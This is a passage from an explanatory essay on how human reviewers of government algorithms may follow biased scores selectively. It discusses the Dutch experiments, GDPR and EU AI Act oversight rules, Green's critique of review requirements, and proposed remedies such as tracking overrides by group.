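| Study | Who decided | What it tested | Bearing on the two biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green and Chen | Lay people | Defendant's race, with and without a score | Supports selective adherence |
| Stevenson and Doleac | Virginia judges | Race and departures from advice | Fits selective adherence or plain discrimination |
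| Selten and colleagues | Police officers | Fit with professional judgment | Supports confirmation bias only |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Hiring and lending professionals | Stated preferences, with and without AI | Counts against selective adherence, weakly |
| Goulas and colleagues | Teachers | AI or human label | Neither; supports automation bias for harsh advice |

The clearest support for selective adherence therefore comes from lay people, as it did in the Netherlands. Among professionals, the Virginia result comes closest to selective adherence, but it is ambiguous in the same way as the Dutch surname effect. The police study shows that experience affects how much officers trust advice, which is weak evidence of prejudice because relying on experience is often reasonable.

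No direct replication of the school-board experiment appears to have come out by December 2026. The original results for citizens and civil servants conflict, and the later studies used different tasks, so we can't tell from them which group was unusual.

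## What the finding means for human oversight

Many governments allow agencies to use error-prone algorithms as long as a person reviews the results. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Algorithms make mistakes, and some of those mistakes fall more heavily on one group.
2. A reviewer can recognise a mistaken recommendation and override it.
3. Reviewers catch mistakes equally well whoever is affected.
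4. So review protects people from the algorithm's mistakes, including the biased ones.

Few people dispute step 1, since mistakes are the reason for having a reviewer. Automation bias undermines step 2, because a caseworker with full authority to override a score may still approve it. Selective adherence undermines step 3, which people can easily assume without noticing.

A reviewer who overrides often may therefore still fail the people most at risk. Uneven review does stop many mistakes, so the argument is still partly right if step 3 is false, but we can no longer conclude that review will correct the algorithm's bias.

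### A worked example

The figures below are an illustration and don't describe any real agency. Suppose an algorithm gives mistaken low scores to 1,000 minority teachers and 1,000 majority teachers, and reviewers dismiss them at the rates found in the Dutch school-board experiments. Citizens dismissed 12.3% of minority teachers and 8.6% of majority teachers, while civil servants dismissed 5.0% and 8.3%. The table also shows what happens if the algorithm wrongly flags minority teachers twice as often.

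| Reviewers act like | Mistaken scores, minority | Mistaken scores, majority | Dismissed, minority | Dismissed, majority | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 1,000 | 1,000 | 123 | 86 | 1.4 |
| Citizens | 2,000 | 1,000 | 246 | 86 | 2.9 |
| Civil servants | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 83 | 0.6 |
| Civil servants | 2,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 83 | 1.2 |

The number of wrongful dismissals is the number of mistaken scores times the share that reviewers follow, so the two biases multiply. If an algorithm makes twice as many mistakes about minority teachers and reviewers follow those mistakes 1.43 times as often, the ratio of wrongful dismissals is 2.86. In the third and fourth rows, reviewers favour minority teachers, but not by enough to offset an algorithm that makes twice as many mistakes about them.

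In the first row, reviewers override about 90% of the mistaken scores, which would look like careful work. In the second row, a fully automatic system would have dismissed 2,000 minority teachers and 1,000 majority teachers. Review cuts both numbers sharply but raises the ratio of minority to majority dismissals from 2 to 2.9. Whether review makes the system fairer depends on whether fairness means fewer people harmed or a more equal risk of harm.

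Unlike selective adherence, automation bias can increase mistaken dismissals without changing the ratio between groups. If busy reviewers in the first row followed twice as many mistaken scores in both groups, they would dismiss 246 minority and 172 majority teachers, twice as many as before, and the ratio would stay at 1.4.

The example assumes that the score causes every dismissal, although some reviewers might have dismissed the same teacher without seeing it. It treats each score as a separate case, whereas participants had to dismiss one of three teachers. It also assumes that reviewers don't become more suspicious when the algorithm flags more minority teachers.

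The rates are uncertain, and they combine advice from algorithms with advice from consultants. If they were based only on the citizens who thought an algorithm had produced the score, the first row would be 116 and 106, and the second 232 and 106. Nearly all of the inequality in the second row would then come from the algorithm.

### What the law requires

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Ben Green, who worked on the *Disparate Interactions* experiment, warns that because the rule covers only "solely" automated decisions, agencies could escape it by adding a reviewer who approves everything. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he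 says that almost any human involvement satisfies the letter of such laws.

In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered when a decision counts as automated, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. According to Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the test is whether the final decision depended decisively on the automated one, even if a person had the power to decide otherwise. If a caseworker acts on nearly every high fraud score for one group but weighs the evidence for another, only the first group might be receiving automated decisions, and a court would have to compare the groups to find out.

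Under the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it. Guidance from the country's data protection regulator, which Green quotes, had already set a similar test, rejecting the idea that a rubber stamp takes a decision outside Article 22. The guidance also treats very frequent agreement with the algorithm as a warning sign. Checking the overall agreement rate could expose rubber-stamping, but it cannot show whether officials follow the algorithm more readily when its advice fits a stereotype.

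The EU's AI Act goes further for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, public benefits and criminal justice. Companies that develop these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output and override it. The companies must also enable reviewers to "remain aware" of automation bias. The current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page.

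No other psychological bias appears in the Act. Laux and Ruschemeier call this choice "somewhat arbitrary" and found no explanation for it in the drafting history. They suggest that lawmakers may prefer reviewers to wrongly reject advice than to wrongly follow it, because rejecting it leaves people in control.

But selective adherence makes this preference less attractive. Suppose a reviewer follows every mistaken score, then takes a course on automation bias and starts to override half of the mistaken scores for majority applicants and a quarter of those for minority applicants. Both groups are better off, but there is now a gap between them. A campaign against automation bias gives reviewers more discretion, which may benefit some groups more than others.

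The omission doesn't make selective review lawful. Article 14 requires oversight to aim to minimise risks to fundamental rights, which include freedom from discrimination, and separate equality laws also apply. But selective review is hard to prove in practice. Laux and Ruschemeier note that one decision is rarely enough to show that a reviewer was biased, and that for many decisions nobody knows the correct outcome. They expect courts to rely on experts who examine records of how reviewers worked, such as how long they spent on each decision.

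Laux and Ruschemeier also see a mismatch in how the EU AI Act assigns responsibility. The provider must make reviewers aware of automation bias, but the agency using the system controls their workload and training. The Act does require the agency to choose reviewers with the necessary competence and authority, and Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this requirement should cover awareness of the bias.

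As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new dates are:

- **2 December 2027** for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and public benefits.
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI in products covered by EU safety law.
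- **2 August 2030** for systems intended for public authorities that were already on the market or in use before the rules took effect, unless a significant design change brings them under the rules sooner.

A welfare agency with an older fraud score may therefore have until 2030 to comply with Article 14. The GDPR and equality law apply in the meantime.

### Can a reviewer make things worse?

Green examined 41 policies on human oversight and concluded that most research gives little reason to expect reviewers to do what the policies ask. Green went further and argued that a review requirement can do harm by making a flawed system seem acceptable.

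In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score that estimates the risk of reoffending, at sentencing. The court doubted the score's accuracy but thought judges' discretion was a sufficient safeguard. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. Green argues that there is no reason to use the score if it never changes a sentence, and that the court's doubts about its accuracy still matter if it does.

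Human review can also shift blame for an algorithm's errors onto the reviewers. After a false facial recognition match led to a Black man's arrest in Detroit, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, who had made a bad mistake but hadn't chosen the software. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

The main reply to Green is that officials with discretion still correct many errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had made some risk scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. Green mentions this result briefly and contrasts it with a study in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgments worse. The Greek teachers who checked grades also removed about half or more of the error, even when they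 thought an algorithm had made it.

This is good evidence for keeping the reviewers, and Green doesn't want to remove them. The disagreement is about whether having reviewers is a good reason to adopt a system. In the second row of the worked example, reviewers save 1,754 of 2,000 minority teachers from wrongful dismissal. If the agency had to use the algorithm, that would be a strong argument for review. An agency that is still deciding should compare the 246 who are still wrongly dismissed with the number its staff would wrongly dismiss without any scores, which can't be estimated from the Dutch experiments.

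Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead. An agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and show evidence that its staff can oversee the algorithm. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, similarly requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

Green doesn't test whether the proposal would improve decisions. Councillors can be as deferential as caseworkers, and they may have less technical knowledge. The proposal's advantage is that it requires evidence while the agency can still decide against the system.

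### Tracking overrides by group

Green also wants agencies to check whether overrides differ by race. This is the most direct way to look for selective adherence, but the results are easy to misread. Suppose an algorithm's low scores are wrong for 40% of the minority applicants who receive them and 20% of the majority applicants who do. A perfect reviewer would override 40% of the low scores in the first group and 20% in the second. If a reviewer overrode 30% in both, the equal rates would look fair, but at least a quarter of the mistakes about minority applicants would go uncorrected.

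An agency needs to find out which scores were wrong, for example by having a second team check a random sample of files without seeing the names. It also needs many cases. An office that reviews 200 low scores a year would need more than ten years to reliably detect a gap as small as the one among Dutch citizens.

Agencies often lack data on ethnicity, which European law treats as sensitive. The 2026 regulation allows agencies that use high-risk systems to process such data when it is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. They must show that other data would not be enough, and delete the sensitive data afterwards. The European Union acknowledges in the preamble that bias can result from the actions of the organisation using a system. Those actions could plausibly include selective review, but the regulation does not require anyone to look for it.

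An agency could learn more by asking caseworkers to record a provisional decision before they see the score. Harsher provisional decisions for one group would suggest ordinary discrimination, while selective adherence is more likely if the score changes more decisions against one group than the other in otherwise similar cases. Green cites experiments in which this kind of prompt improved people's use of algorithmic advice, but caseworkers may become biased toward their first decision instead.

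Tracking can reveal a problem, but none of this shows that it makes reviewers fairer. Nobody knows whether reviewers who expect to justify their decisions become less prejudiced.

### Testing people and systems together

A vendor's accuracy figures describe only the algorithm. Green argues that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they should test how people use it, first with lay people, because those experiments are quick and cheap, and then with the professionals who would use it.

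Earlier experiments support testing a system together with the people who will use it. The Joint Research Centre found that a fair system didn't remove recruiters' and bankers' own preferences, which testing the system alone could not have shown. The Dutch results show that testing with professionals is essential, because an agency that had tested only citizens would have expected the opposite of what civil servants did.

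A good test would randomly vary the name on each file and have some reviewers see no score. It should also include some wrong scores, so that the agency can measure how well reviewers correct them for each demographic group. Professionals may behave better when they know someone is studying them, so the agency would still need to monitor real decisions even if reviewers did well on the test.

### Explaining the algorithm's bias

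Another idea is to warn reviewers about the algorithm's bias when they make each decision. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested this with 48 Americans who had no special expertise. Each decided eight parole cases alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. The researchers simulated both the recommendations and the charts.

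Daish and colleagues measured racial bias as the absolute difference between each participant's accuracy for Black and for white candidates. The average gap fell from 26.6 to 11.1 percentage points, which they interpret as a large improvement in fairness.

But luck seriously distorts this measure. A participant deciding alone judged only four Black and four white candidates, so one lucky guess could change the gap by 25 points. With more decisions, luck tends to even out and the gap shrinks, even if nobody becomes fairer. The last column below shows the average gap to expect from unbiased participants who are right 60% of the time, about as often as these participants were.

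| Condition | Decisions | Reported gap | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 | about 27 |
| AI recommendation | 16 | 16.7 | about 19 |
| Recommendation and bias chart | 32 | 11.1 | about 14 |

The reported gaps are no larger than chance alone would produce. Daish and colleagues say that a simulation before the study found no significant problem with the unequal numbers of decisions, but this calculation suggests there is one. Their results don't show that the charts made anyone fairer, or even that the participants were biased to begin with. Giving everyone the same number of cases in each condition would be a simple improvement.

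The charts didn't significantly change how often participants agreed with the AI either (58.9% without them and 56.6% with them), and they made the system harder to use. Other kinds of explanation have a mixed record. Green cites studies in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations, and they made no significant difference to Dutch police officers' trust.

### Awareness of discrimination

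Agencies could also train reviewers to recognise their own biases, although Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after people were trained and explicitly told to check the system. Training may work better against selective adherence, because an official who knows about a stereotype can try to resist it.

The Dutch civil servants are the most encouraging example, if they did learn from the childcare benefits scandal. But an afternoon course may not have the same effect as a national scandal that brought down a government. And even if awareness caused their reversal, they still didn't treat teachers equally, because they were harsher on those from the majority. Training would have to make reviewers check every file with the same care. If it only made them reluctant to act against minority applicants, mistakes about everyone else could go uncorrected.
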